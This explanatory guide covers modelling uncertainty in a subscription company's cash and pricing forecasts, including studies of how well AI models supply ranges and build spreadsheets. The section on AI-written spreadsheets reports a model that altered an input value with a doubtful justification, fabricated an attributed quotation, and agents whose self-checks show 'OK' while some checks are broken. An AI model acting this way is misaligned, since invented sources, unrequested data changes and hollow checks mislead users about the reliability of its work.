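The square root allows for error in the average. The multiplier t is 1.53 for five years, instead of the usual 1.28, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. (Excel calculates it with T.INV.2T(0.2, 4), where 4 is the number of years minus one.) The interval runs from 1.8% to 4.2%, four times as wide as the one from six months of cancellations. The chance that churn exceeds 4% is now about 14%.

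This calculation treats the five years as a fair sample of what can happen. If they include no recession and no serious new competitor, the managers have to add such events themselves. For example, they might think there is a 10% chance that a rival launches a product that doubles churn. The simulation would then double the churn rate in one trial in ten, which would raise the chance of running out of cash from 14% to about 21%. The managers can discuss the 10% and the doubling separately, which is easier than arguing about a single "highest" value.

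A young company has no such history and must use data from similar companies. It should look at how much churn changed from one year to the next within each company. Differences between the companies' usual churn rates are less relevant, because the young company already knows roughly what its own rate is. If one year's churn was between 0.8 and 1.6 times the previous year's in 80% of cases, a company now at 3% would use a range of 2.4% to 4.8%. Published figures often leave out companies that failed, so the true upper end is probably higher.

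Similar companies' past forecast errors are useful too. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) compares firms' sales forecasts with their results a year later. The 589 retailers in the comparison were off by only about 6% on average, but the errors varied widely between firms. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, about one retailer in three missed by a factor of more than 1.35. A retailer that plans for sales within 10% of its forecast assumes it can predict far better than its peers.

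### The shape between the numbers

Three numbers don't fully describe a distribution, so the tool or its user must also choose a shape. Four shapes are common in business tools, including the triangular distribution used so far.

A *PERT* distribution uses the same three values as the triangle but has a smooth curve that puts more weight near the most likely value. Its average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which is 3.33% for the company, compared with 3.67% for the triangle.

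PERT is a special case of the *beta* distribution, a flexible family of curves between two fixed ends. A user who chooses a beta distribution directly must also set two numbers that control its shape. In PERT, the 4 in the formula sets them, and some tools let the user change it. A user who is more confident in the most likely value can raise it to 8.

In a *lognormal* distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that change by percentages and cannot fall below zero. It has no highest value, so the user usually enters two percentiles. With a 10th percentile of 2% and a 90th percentile of 6%, the most likely value is 2.9%, close to the managers' 3%.

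The table applies all four to the managers' numbers.

| Shape | How it uses 2% and 6% | 90th percentile of churn | Chance of running out of cash | Chance of churn above 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, weight of 8 | Lowest and highest | 4.0% | 9% | 0% |
| PERT | Lowest and highest | 4.3% | 19% | 0% |
| Triangular | Lowest and highest | 4.9% | 33% | 0% |
| Lognormal | 10th and 90th percentiles | 6.0% | 37% | 10% |

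The differences are larger in bad years. At the 90th percentile of churn, the company ends the year $22,000 short with the PERT distribution, $59,000 short with the triangular and $126,000 short with the lognormal.

PERT is reasonable when the ends of the range really are extreme and the most likely value is well supported. It is a risky default for guesses, because people tend to set the ends too close together and PERT makes outcomes near those ends even rarer. The bell curve's drawback is its symmetry. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical trials use expert judgment, warns that symmetric shapes force experts to hold symmetric beliefs. It also found that researchers often kept badly fitting shapes for mathematical convenience. A bell curve also fits churn poorly when it is usually 3%, because it has more room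 to rise than to fall.

### "Highest possible" and the 90th percentile

A manager who enters 6% as the highest churn may mean that anything above 6% is impossible, or only that it would be surprising. In the triangular distribution, 6% is the maximum possible value, so the 90th percentile is lower, at 4.9%.

Suppose the manager meant that churn has a 1-in-10 chance of being above 6% and a 1-in-10 chance of being below 2%. A triangular distribution with those percentiles and a peak at 3% runs from about 0.7% to 7.9%. The chance of running out of cash is then 43% instead of 33%, even though the three numbers on the form are the same.

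Surveys suggest that when managers give a best and worst case, they rarely mean that results outside that range are impossible. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (*Uncertainty and Change*, 2021, revised 2025) asked German manufacturers for their sales growth in the coming quarter in the best and worst possible cases. The 1,005 firms answered repeatedly between 2013 and 2019, a calm period for the German economy. Actual sales growth fell outside the range half the time, about a quarter of the time above the best case and a quarter below the worst. Most respondents were top managers, and their central forecasts were right on average.

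Gaboury, Utting and Suvankulov (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Do Firms' Sales Expectations Hit the Mark?*, which analyzes a Bank of Canada survey. Business leaders name five growth rates for the coming year, from "lowest" to "highest", and give each a probability. On average, they gave their lowest rate a probability of 18% and their highest 9%. A triangular distribution with those rates as its minimum and maximum would give both almost no probability.

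An input form can avoid the confusion by asking for the value that churn has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The tool can then calculate the ends of the distribution.

### How narrow executives' ranges are

People can give too narrow a range even when the question is clear. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a quarterly survey of US finance executives from 2001 to 2011. The executives gave their expected return for the S&P 500 stock index over the next year, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval.

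Only 36% of the 13,346 intervals contained the actual return. About 31% of the returns fell below the interval and 33% above it, so general optimism can't explain the result. The average interval ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points, while the middle 80% of one-year returns from 1950 to 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calmest years of the survey, just 59% of intervals contained the actual return. When markets were volatile, executives lowered the bottom of their intervals, but not by enough, and a smaller share contained the return than in quiet times.

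Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. In one survey, researchers asked executives how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubles every year. Executives whose answers were further from the correct answer, 20, did not give narrower intervals.

A short calculation shows how much wider the intervals should have been. Suppose errors follow a bell curve centered on the forecast. An interval that contains 36% of outcomes extends 0.47 standard deviations to each side, while one that contains 80% extends 1.28. The ratio is

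1.28 / 0.47 ≈ 2.7

The historical returns give a similar factor of 42.2 / 14.5 = 2.9. The factor is larger if extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve.

For the subscription company, the managers' triangular distribution for churn has an 80% interval from 2.6% to 4.9%. If the managers are as overconfident as these executives, it should be 2.7 times as wide. Stretching it around its middle value of 3.55% moves the 90th percentile to 7.2%. The chance of running out of cash rises only from 33% to 43%, but the shortfall at the 90th percentile of churn rises from $59,000 to about $195,000, so the company would need to raise more than three times as much money to have a 90% chance of not running out.

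Executives know more about their own customers than about the stock market, so they might estimate churn better than stock returns. The researchers therefore asked 331 executives for the same kind of interval for the returns on their own companies' investments. The answers implied a standard deviation of only 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for the return on invested capital at public companies. This comparison is rough because a project's return over its whole life should vary less than a company's return in a single year, and nobody observed how the projects turned out. But an executive who was one standard deviation more overconfident about the market was, on average, 0.42 standard deviations more overconfident about the company's own projects. The link was slightly stronger among those most involved in investment decisions.

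### Do executives learn from their misses?

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey and tracked executives who answered more than once. Coverage fell to 24% in the surveys since late 2011, bringing the figure for the whole period down to 31.5%. The average forecast matched the actual figure of 5.0% a year, so coverage was low because the intervals were too narrow.

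Executives did react to a miss, but only a little. Those whose interval missed the actual return made their next one about 2 points wider, starting from an average of 12.3 points. At that pace, it would take 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that past returns suggest. In practice the effect shrank, from 3 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth. Executives whose interval contained the return made the next one narrower. Those who started with the narrowest intervals learned the least.

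Sonsino and Roth (2025), in *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity*, find that finance chiefs give wider intervals when their forecasts are more extreme. This correction is partial, because optimistic chiefs still assume less than half the volatility implied by option prices.

### Forecasts of a company's own sales

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports the largest test of companies' own forecasts. The test, run with a US payments company, compared 6,594 firms' forecasts with the revenue the company processed for them. Half of the firms had two employees or fewer, and the owner usually made the forecast. Between 2019 and 2024 the firms made 18,060 forecasts of their revenue for the next three months, most with a cash reward for accuracy.

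Only 18% of the forecasts were within 10% of the actual revenue, and on average they were 16% too high. Owners estimated, on average, a 63% chance of being within 10%. From late 2020 the firms also gave their lowest and highest scenarios, and 39.4% of results fell outside that range. Firms that received no help would have forecast slightly better by repeating last quarter's sales figure.

The next table compares the three studies that measured coverage. The last column uses the same bell-curve calculation as before.

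| Study | Forecast | Range requested | Results inside the range | Widening needed for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Stock market, one year | 10th to 90th percentile | 36% | 2.7 times |
| Bachmann and colleagues | Own sales, one quarter | Worst to best possible | 50% | 1.9 times |
| Bloom and colleagues | Own revenue, three months | Lowest to highest | 61% | 1.5 times |

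The factors are smaller for companies' own sales, but the firms in those two studies were giving best and worst cases, which should contain nearly every outcome. The US firms were also too optimistic on average, so they needed to lower their ranges as well as widen them. No single factor is right for every company, but until a company has enough past forecasts of its own to score, multiplying the width of managers' ranges by one and a half to three is a useful test of whether a decision depends on their confidence.

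The Canadian survey also suggests that managers' ranges are too narrow. Gaboury and colleagues report that firms' stated probabilities implied an average standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points for next year's sales growth. Actual growth varied across firms with a standard deviation of 33 points, and differences in their forecasts explain little of that variation. Seasonal sales and rough reporting probably inflate the gap, but even the firm at the 90th percentile of stated uncertainty had an implied standard deviation of only 11.8 points. Firms that stated more uncertainty made larger forecast errors, so a manager's ranges can show which inputs are more uncertain than others even if all the ranges are too narrow.

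### Better ways to ask

Bloom and colleagues also ran four randomized experiments on their firms. In the first, owners had to look up their last three months' revenue in their payment account before forecasting. In the second, they were offered up to $400 for accuracy. In the third, they practiced on up to ten imaginary businesses. In the fourth, they described their lowest to highest scenarios before giving the main forecast instead of after it.

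| Experiment | Change in results outside the range | Change in forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up past revenue | −3.3 points (from 41%) | +2.0 points (from 17%) |
| Each extra $100 of reward | No clear effect | +0.9 points |
| Practice forecasts | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Scenarios first | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Looking at the records was the only step that improved the ranges, and it added about 45 seconds to the survey. About 38% of results still fell outside the ranges, and owners who had looked at the records once were no more accurate in the next survey. A tool should therefore show the past figures every time a user sets a range.

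Practice halved the errors on the imaginary businesses but did not improve owners' forecasts of their own revenue. The exercise taught them to predict a single number, so training in setting ranges might still help. But the executives learned slowly from real misses, which is a reason not to expect much from such training.

The form of the question can also affect the estimate. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways to ask. An interviewer can name a value and ask for its probability ("How likely is churn above 4%?") or name a probability and ask for the value ("What churn rate is equally likely to be too high or too low?"). Mentioning a value can pull the answer toward it, an effect called *anchoring*. A manager who has just read "3%" in the plan may stay close to that figure, so it makes sense to ask about the high and low ends of the range before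 showing the plan.

Asking for each percentile separately allows the range to be lopsided, but it is not enough by itself to make the range reliable. The finance executives answered this kind of question, and only 36% of their intervals contained the result.

Another method asks people to spread probability over every possible outcome. In the "roulette" version, which *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes, they place chips in bins to build a histogram. A manager with 20 chips, worth 5% each, might place them like this:

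| Churn | Below 2% | 2–3% | 3–4% | 4–5% | 5–6% | Above 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Seven chips are above 4%, which gives a 35% chance of running out of cash without the manager having to choose a triangle or curve. The bin above 6% also makes the manager consider an outcome that a "highest" value would exclude. The firms in the US and Canadian surveys also gave probabilities, but only to a few scenarios they had chosen themselves, so they didn't have to consider outcomes outside those scenarios. Bins also have problems. *Survey design and professional forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) points out that abrupt breaks in the data from a long-running US survey that uses bins make it hard to track uncertainty over time.

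People can also estimate a range themselves. In a four-step method, they give the lowest value, the highest value, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the range contains the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this method to reduce experts' overconfidence. Suppose a manager gives a range of 2% to 5% with a best guess of 3%, and is 60% confident in the range. A common way to get an 80% interval is to multiply the distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 1.7% to 5.7%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the factor should be 1.52, which gives 1.5% to 6.0%. Both adjustments rely on the stated confidence, which can be far off, as it was for the US owners who put their chances at 63%.

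Finally, a company can ask several people for estimates. In the same methodology, each expert makes a private estimate with written reasons, discusses disagreements with the group, and then revises the estimate before someone combines them. The private first round keeps the most senior person from setting everyone's starting point. *Cooke's method* gives more weight to people whose earlier ranges were accurate and informative, which requires a record of their past answers or a set of test questions.

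The width of the input range depends on how the company combines the managers' answers. Suppose three managers give 80% intervals for churn of 2–4%, 3–5% and 4–6%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 3–5%, which is no wider than each manager's own interval and hides their disagreement. A better method is to pick one manager at random in each trial and draw churn from that person's distribution. If the three distributions are bell-shaped, the combined 80% interval is about 2.5% to 5.5%, or 1.5 times as wide.

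Combining people's estimates doesn't help when they all overlook the same risk. Boutros and colleagues had answers from 280 finance executives in the survey of early 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, and none of the executives' intervals contained the following year's stock return.

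## Using AI models to supply the ranges and build the model

A manager can describe the subscription company to an AI spreadsheet, ask whether the cash will last the year, and get a finished simulation within minutes. The AI model estimates the inputs, such as the highest likely churn, and writes the formulas that turn them into a cash balance. The inputs and the formulas need separate checks, because the manager can test a formula with a calculator right away but can't compare the churn range with actual churn until the year is over.

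### Ranges from general knowledge

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven AI models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans score extremely high on conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models could not repeat a published figure. For each question, a model gave its best estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

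The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was 42.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model.

Ranges this narrow would make the subscription company look safe. Suppose an AI model puts next year's churn at 3%, with a 95% range of 2.5% to 3.5%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, churn has practically no chance of exceeding 4%, the level at which the company runs out of cash. But if the range should be 3.5 times as wide, which is roughly what Opus 4.5's coverage implies, the chance is 13%.

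Giving the models more time to reason made their ranges somewhat wider but did not significantly improve coverage. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company.

The models' estimates of percentages from a US health survey also tended to be too low, with a median of 18.0% compared with a true median of 40.3%. Ranges centered on estimates like these need to be shifted as well as widened.

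Hobor and colleagues could correct the ranges afterwards using questions with known answers, and they report that the ranges had to be two to five times as wide. But their formula extends the range on each side of the estimate by that multiple of its full original width, so the corrected ranges are four to ten times as wide as the originals.

In a small additional test, the researchers let models search the web. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

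Search was much more useful in *FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 12 AI models could forecast the outcomes of 230 real events. Access to a news archive and other research tools improved the forecasts of all 12. The difference is probably that news articles often discuss a coming event, whereas few web pages contain an obscure statistic about one group of people. A company's own churn is more like the obscure statistic, although a search might find a competitor's price cut that will affect it.

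Asking a model for a higher level of confidence may not make its ranges much more reliable either. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% ranges and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99% ranges.

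### An estimate worth about five observations

A poor estimate can still be better than none. Renda, Ross and colleagues (*OPENESTIMATE*, 2025) asked six AI models to estimate 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance, such as the average funding raised by particular kinds of company. The AI estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five randomly chosen cases from the data. One model, o4-mini, was more accurate than a five-case sample for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the company statistics and 37% of the job statistics.

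The researchers also combined o4-mini's estimates with samples of data. For company finance, the combination was more accurate than the sample alone 70% of the time with five cases and 82% with 30. For health, it was more accurate 70% of the time with five cases but had no advantage with 30. The comparison is lenient because the alternative used a starting estimate that contained almost no information. It still suggests that an AI estimate can help a company with few records.

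A similar calculation works for churn. Suppose an AI model estimates monthly churn at 4%, with an 80% interval of 2% to 6%. Expressed as a beta distribution, this estimate has the same weight as observing 156 customers for a month and seeing 6.25 of them cancel. A new company with 100 customers had one cancellation last month, so its combined estimate is

(6.25 + 1) / (156 + 100) = 2.8%

The invented subscription company has 6,000 monthly customer observations and 180 cancellations. Its combined estimate is

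(6.25 + 180) / (156 + 6,000) = 3.0%

The AI estimate hardly affects the second company's result, but it raises the new company's from the 1% in its records to 2.8%. If the AI interval should have been 2.7 times as wide, as the finance executives' intervals should have been, the AI estimate should get the weight of only 21 customers. The new company's combined estimate then falls to 1.5%. An overconfident estimate does harm even when combined with real data, because it gets too much weight. Both results describe current churn, and next year's range still has to be wider.

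Renda and colleagues also found overconfidence, though it varied by subject. For company finance, even the best models needed three of their own standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values, instead of the usual 1.28. Changing the instructions, the reasoning effort or the form of the question made little difference. The models also tended to estimate too high, whereas the estimates of health percentages in the test by Hobor and colleagues were too low, so a user cannot apply the same correction to both.

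### Where the ranges were about right

Newer evidence is more favorable. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six AI models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their knowledge cutoffs. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but only 862 were a fair test of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

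For five of the six models, 80% intervals contained the result 74.7% to 82.9% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was 65.3%. Predictions with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so interval width was a useful sign of which predictions to trust less.

The studies set different confidence levels for their ranges, so their coverage figures are hard to compare. The last column of the table converts the figures to one scale, using the same bell-curve calculation as for the executives.

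| Study | AI model | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 times |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20.0% | 7.7 times |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 1.8 times |
| Vivalt | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 times |
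| Vivalt | Five newer models | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | Little or none |

Progress in AI does not explain most of this gap. GPT-5.1 is slightly older than GPT-5.2, yet its ranges for experiments needed far less widening than GPT-5.2's ranges for population statistics. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with good coverage, directly followed Opus 4.5.

The amount of information in the request may matter more. Vivalt's models received a full study plan, while the models in the other test received a question of one or two sentences. Estimates tended to be more accurate for experiments with longer plans, but this could also be because well-documented studies are easier to predict. It also doesn't show whether the intervals contained the actual result more often.

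The effects of experiments may also be easier to forecast. Many are close to zero, so a forecaster who always predicts "no effect" is rarely far off. Part of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of participants. A forecaster can estimate that part from the planned sample size, and the models were instructed to include it. A forecaster asked about the level of churn has no such help. Neither study gave the same models both kinds of question, so the evidence cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

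None of these studies tests AI-generated ranges for a company's own churn, cash or response to a price change. The nearest evidence is the company funding data and one shop-pricing experiment in Vivalt's sample, but there is no separate coverage figure for that experiment. A request for a churn range with no supporting detail looks more like the questions that produced narrow ranges than like a detailed study plan. Until someone tests this directly, a company should assume such a range is too narrow.

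### Spreadsheets written by AI

AI models are better at building a small model than at supplying its inputs. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Anthropic's Excel add-in five business problems from their teaching, ranging from 130 words and 11 numbers to 1,420 words and about 100 numbers. They compared the results with spreadsheets they knew to be right, first with the original inputs and then with changed ones. Claude's models were correct for all five. The longest problem had taken Grossman half a day to model, and Claude did it in minutes.

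There were two warning signs. First, in the longest case, Claude changed one of the data values. This affected the answer only in the sixth significant digit, but the same kind of change to a churn rate could matter a great deal. Claude said the change made the calculation more stable, but Grossman, who has expertise in such calculations, did not believe this. Second, when the researchers asked why Haiku, the cheapest model, had disappeared from the add-in, Claude answered with a quotation it attributed to a technology website. They could not find the quotation there, and when they asked about the source, Claude said it had invented the quotation.

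Haiku sometimes made glaring errors before it became unavailable, while the two stronger models made none in the formulas. Grossman and Hsu therefore expect AI models to make experienced analysts much more productive but doubt the models' value for beginners, who cannot tell whether the output is right.

They tested sensitivity analysis, scenarios and optimization, but not simulation. The add-in could not use Excel's Data Table command, a common way to rerun a model thousands of times, and this would matter for a simulation. Claude instead put the whole model into one formula and copied it down the sheet. This gave correct results, but the copies do not update when someone changes the logic of the original model. A company that later added seasonal sales to its cash forecast could end up with a file whose simulation results still come from the old model.

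AI models perform worse on larger tasks. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Each agent had to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, the hardest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. A spreadsheet passed only if all its answers were correct and it met most of a long list of standards for clarity and ease of reuse. Judged on correct answers alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but none solved more than 59% of the rest.

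The researchers attributed 44% of failures across all agents to misreading the instructions and 28% to weak professional judgment. One agent, for example, paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. Among the strongest agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of failures, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for only 13%.

A misread input is hard to notice because every formula can still be valid. If an AI model took the subscription company's 3% monthly churn as an annual rate, it would set monthly churn at only 0.25%. The company would then appear to end the year with about $290,000 instead of $70,000.

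Simulation also requires judgments that a user may not know about. Someone who asks an AI model to "simulate monthly churn" could get a simulation that draws one churn rate for the whole year or a new one every month. For this company, the chance of running out of cash is 33% with a single draw and 12% with monthly draws.

The checks that agents add to their own spreadsheets offer limited reassurance. In one case, an agent forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of spreadsheets, the overall status cell could show "OK" while some of the checks were broken. One such cell used Excel's COUNTIF function to count the checks marked "FAIL", but COUNTIF ignores cells that contain an error message, so it missed the broken checks.

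The same mistake could distort a simulation. If a spreadsheet uses COUNTIF to count the trials that end with less than zero cash, then divides the count by 10,000, every trial that produces an error counts as a success.

Such problems might be easier to catch if users can see each step. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel add-in that pauses after each important change. It shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and the user can correct that step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once.

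| Average per session | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in the user's explanation of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The difference in explanations is statistically significant, so people understood the agent's work better. But they completed hardly any more of the task correctly, and with so few participants the difference in problems noticed could be due to chance. PISTA also increased trust, and one participant felt less need to check thoroughly as a result. People who watch the steps therefore still need to check the numbers.

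### Checking what the AI model supplied

The subscription company's cash model is smaller than most of these test cases, so a current AI model will probably write the two equations correctly. The ranges and how the AI interprets the request need more attention. The following steps take perhaps an hour for a cash model this size.

1. Define each input precisely and include the relevant facts about the company. "Average monthly churn among our paying customers next year" is much harder to misread than "churn". It also makes clear that the range should describe this company. An AI model might know the average churn of all software companies to within half a point, even though individual companies differ by far more.

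2. Ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with a source for each figure. Open the sources and check that they contain the numbers. If a figure has no source, label it as a guess in the spreadsheet, so that later readers do not mistake it for data.

3. Repeat the request several times in new conversations and compare the answers. If the highest churn comes back as 5% in one conversation and 8% in another, the company's chance of running out of cash depends heavily on which one the user happened to keep. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Vivalt's repeated forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.97, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer reflects only part of the range a model would consider possible. If they are right, it is better to keep the lowest low figure and the highest high figure than to average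 them.

4. Replace AI figures with company records wherever they exist. For the other inputs, test the decision with a range two or three times as wide, as with managers' ranges. If the decision changes, the company should look for better data before acting.

5. Recompute one trial by hand. Ask for the inputs and monthly results of a single trial, then work through them with a calculator. With churn at 4.45%, the company should have about 995 customers and $549,500 after the first month, and be $30,000 short at the end of the year. The monthly figures also show whether churn stays the same all year or changes every month. Then set churn to zero. The company should finish with 1,480 customers and $312,000, and any other result means that the formulas or the fixed inputs are wrong.

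Sometimes these steps show that every important input is a guess. Ye and colleagues instructed their forecasting agents to skip the calculation then, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". The subscription company's managers would lose little by doing the same. The table of fixed churn rates already shows that cash runs out during the year if churn stays above 4%, so they can discuss how likely that is without giving a percentage.

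## Comparing a price rise with no change

The subscription company's managers are considering raising the monthly price from $100 to $110. They can simulate both options, but they have to estimate how customers would react to a price the company has never charged.

### What a higher price does

A higher price brings in more money from each customer who stays, but it also leads some customers to cancel and discourages others from signing up. *Price elasticity* measures this reaction as the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price rise reduces the quantity sold by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. A small price rise increases revenue if the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and reduces it if the elasticity is below −1.

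For a subscription business, the elasticity depends on when someone measures it. Suppose the higher price raises monthly churn from 3% to 4% and the company still signs up 40 customers a month. After one month it has 1,000 customers instead of 1,010, an elasticity of about −0.1, so a manager who checked then would conclude that customers hardly care about the price. After 12 months it has 1,000 instead of 1,102, an elasticity of about −0.9. If both churn rates lasted indefinitely, the company would settle at 1,000 customers instead of 1,333, an elasticity of −2.5.

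### The horizon can reverse the verdict

With 3% churn, the company ends the year with $70,000 at the old price and would end it with $197,000 at the new price if no customers reacted to the increase. The increase still leaves the company better off if the number of monthly payments over the year, about 12,700 at 3% churn, falls by less than an eleventh and so stays above 11,546. That happens if churn stays below about 4.7%.

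At 4.7% the two options leave the same cash, but the higher price leaves 936 customers instead of 1,102, or 15% fewer. The company then starts its second year collecting about $7,000 a month less than it would have at the old price, and by the end of that year it is $164,000 behind. Over a longer horizon, a smaller increase in churn is enough to make the price rise leave less cash than no change.

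| Horizon | Churn at which the rise breaks even |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.9% |
| 12 months | 4.7% |
| 24 months | 4.0% |
| 36 months | 3.8% |
| Indefinite | 3.3% |

It also matters whether the extra cancellations continue. The next table compares one extra point of churn every month with four extra points in each of the first three months only. Both add 12 points over the first year.

| Cash gained by the rise after | One extra point permanently | Four extra points for three months |
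|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 24 months | −$1,000 | $49,000 |
| 36 months | −$122,000 | $128,000 |

If churn stays permanently higher, the gain from the price rise peaks in month 11, so a one-year forecast shows it near its highest point. If churn rises only briefly, the same forecast shows almost no gain, even though the price rise is a good decision.

Lost sign-ups also cost money. At $110 and 4% churn, one extra sign-up every month is worth about $7,400 over the year, so a fall from 40 to 33 sign-ups a month would cancel the $50,000 gain.

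### Evidence from price experiments

An experiment that assigns prices to customers at random gives the most reliable estimate. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, report one from 2015 at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. The company showed each of 7,867 prospective business customers one of ten monthly prices from $19 to $399. At the usual price of $99, 24% signed up, compared with 18% at $199, so doubling the price reduced sign-ups by only a quarter. The estimated elasticity at $99 was −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to −0.26. ZipRecruiter soon raised its price to $249.

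With the same elasticity, a 10% price rise would reduce the invented company's sign-ups from 40 to 38.7 a month and cost it about $10,000 over the year. But the experiment covered only new customers, and existing customers may react differently to a rise.

ZipRecruiter's customers also left quickly at any price. Of those who signed up at $99, 38% stayed at least four months, compared with 27% at $249. The first payment therefore made up much of a customer's value, and the prices ranked similarly over one month and four. At 3% churn, the invented company's customers stay for 33 months on average, so it has more to lose from later cancellations. The retention estimates were rough even in ZipRecruiter's large experiment. Only 19% stayed four months at $199, a smaller share than at $249, probably because each of these groups had only about 140 paying customers.

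*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used payment-card records from ten large services. A few of these services changed their prices slightly, mostly raising them by $1 or $2, and the effect on cancellations by existing subscribers was negligible.

The same records suggest that some customers react late. Cancellations jumped in the month when a customer's card was replaced, because the customer usually had to enter new payment details and therefore think about the subscription. In one of the study's two models, inattention explains this pattern, and customers make an active choice in an estimated 18% of months on average, with a range of 4% to 50% across services. At 18%, 55% of customers would not have reconsidered after three months (0.82³), and 9% would not have after a year. A notice about the new price could prompt them sooner, but *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing*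 (2025) uses a 90-day window for delayed cancellations in its churn model, which may still be too short.

A company can sometimes predict the long-term effect without waiting for it. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) ran two discount experiments on digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*, one with about 45,000 people and one with about 95,000, in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. They used older records to learn how six months of payments and reading predict revenue over a longer period, then used that relationship to make predictions for the people in the experiments. In the first experiment, using these predictions to choose who should get a discount worked about as well as using the actual long-term results, and better than using short-term results alone. The method needs several years of records and assumes that early behavior captures the discount's later effects.

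### Evidence from past rises and surveys

Past price rises show how existing customers behaved, but other things usually changed at the same time. According to The Streamable's *Netflix Saw 3.6 Million Cancelations, High Churn Tied to Price Increase* (2022), Netflix's monthly churn was 2.1–2.2% after its rises in 2019 and 2020, but 3.1–3.3% after the one in January 2022. A controversial film had pushed it even higher, to 3.6%, in September 2020. *Cutting the cord was supposed to save money* (Sataua, 2026) reports that after another rise in March 2026, churn was 2% in May, the same as over the previous year. One company's customers can therefore react differently to similar rises.

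Peacock and Apple TV+ each raised their prices by $3 in the summer of 2025, and churn at each rose by almost two percentage points. HBO Max had not raised its price, but its churn also rose, from 6% in July to 9% in September, so the price increases may not explain the rise at the other two services. StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* suggests the start of the football season and newly launched rival services as possible reasons.

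Churn doubled at Disney+ and Hulu that September, when Disney briefly suspended the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel. The company announced a price rise the day after the suspension ended, according to MediaPost, so the two effects cannot be separated using monthly figures.

Most of these jumps did not last. By May 2026, churn was back to 5% at Apple TV and HBO Max, 4% at Hulu and 3% at Disney+, according to Sataua, although HBO Max, Hulu and Disney+ had all raised prices in October. This resembles the short burst in the table more than a permanent increase. Churn may have fallen partly because the customers most likely to cancel had already left. All these churn figures come from the research firm Antenna, which samples people who agreed to share their purchase data. Ring points out in *Churning out six insights on streaming* that this sample does not represent all consumers.

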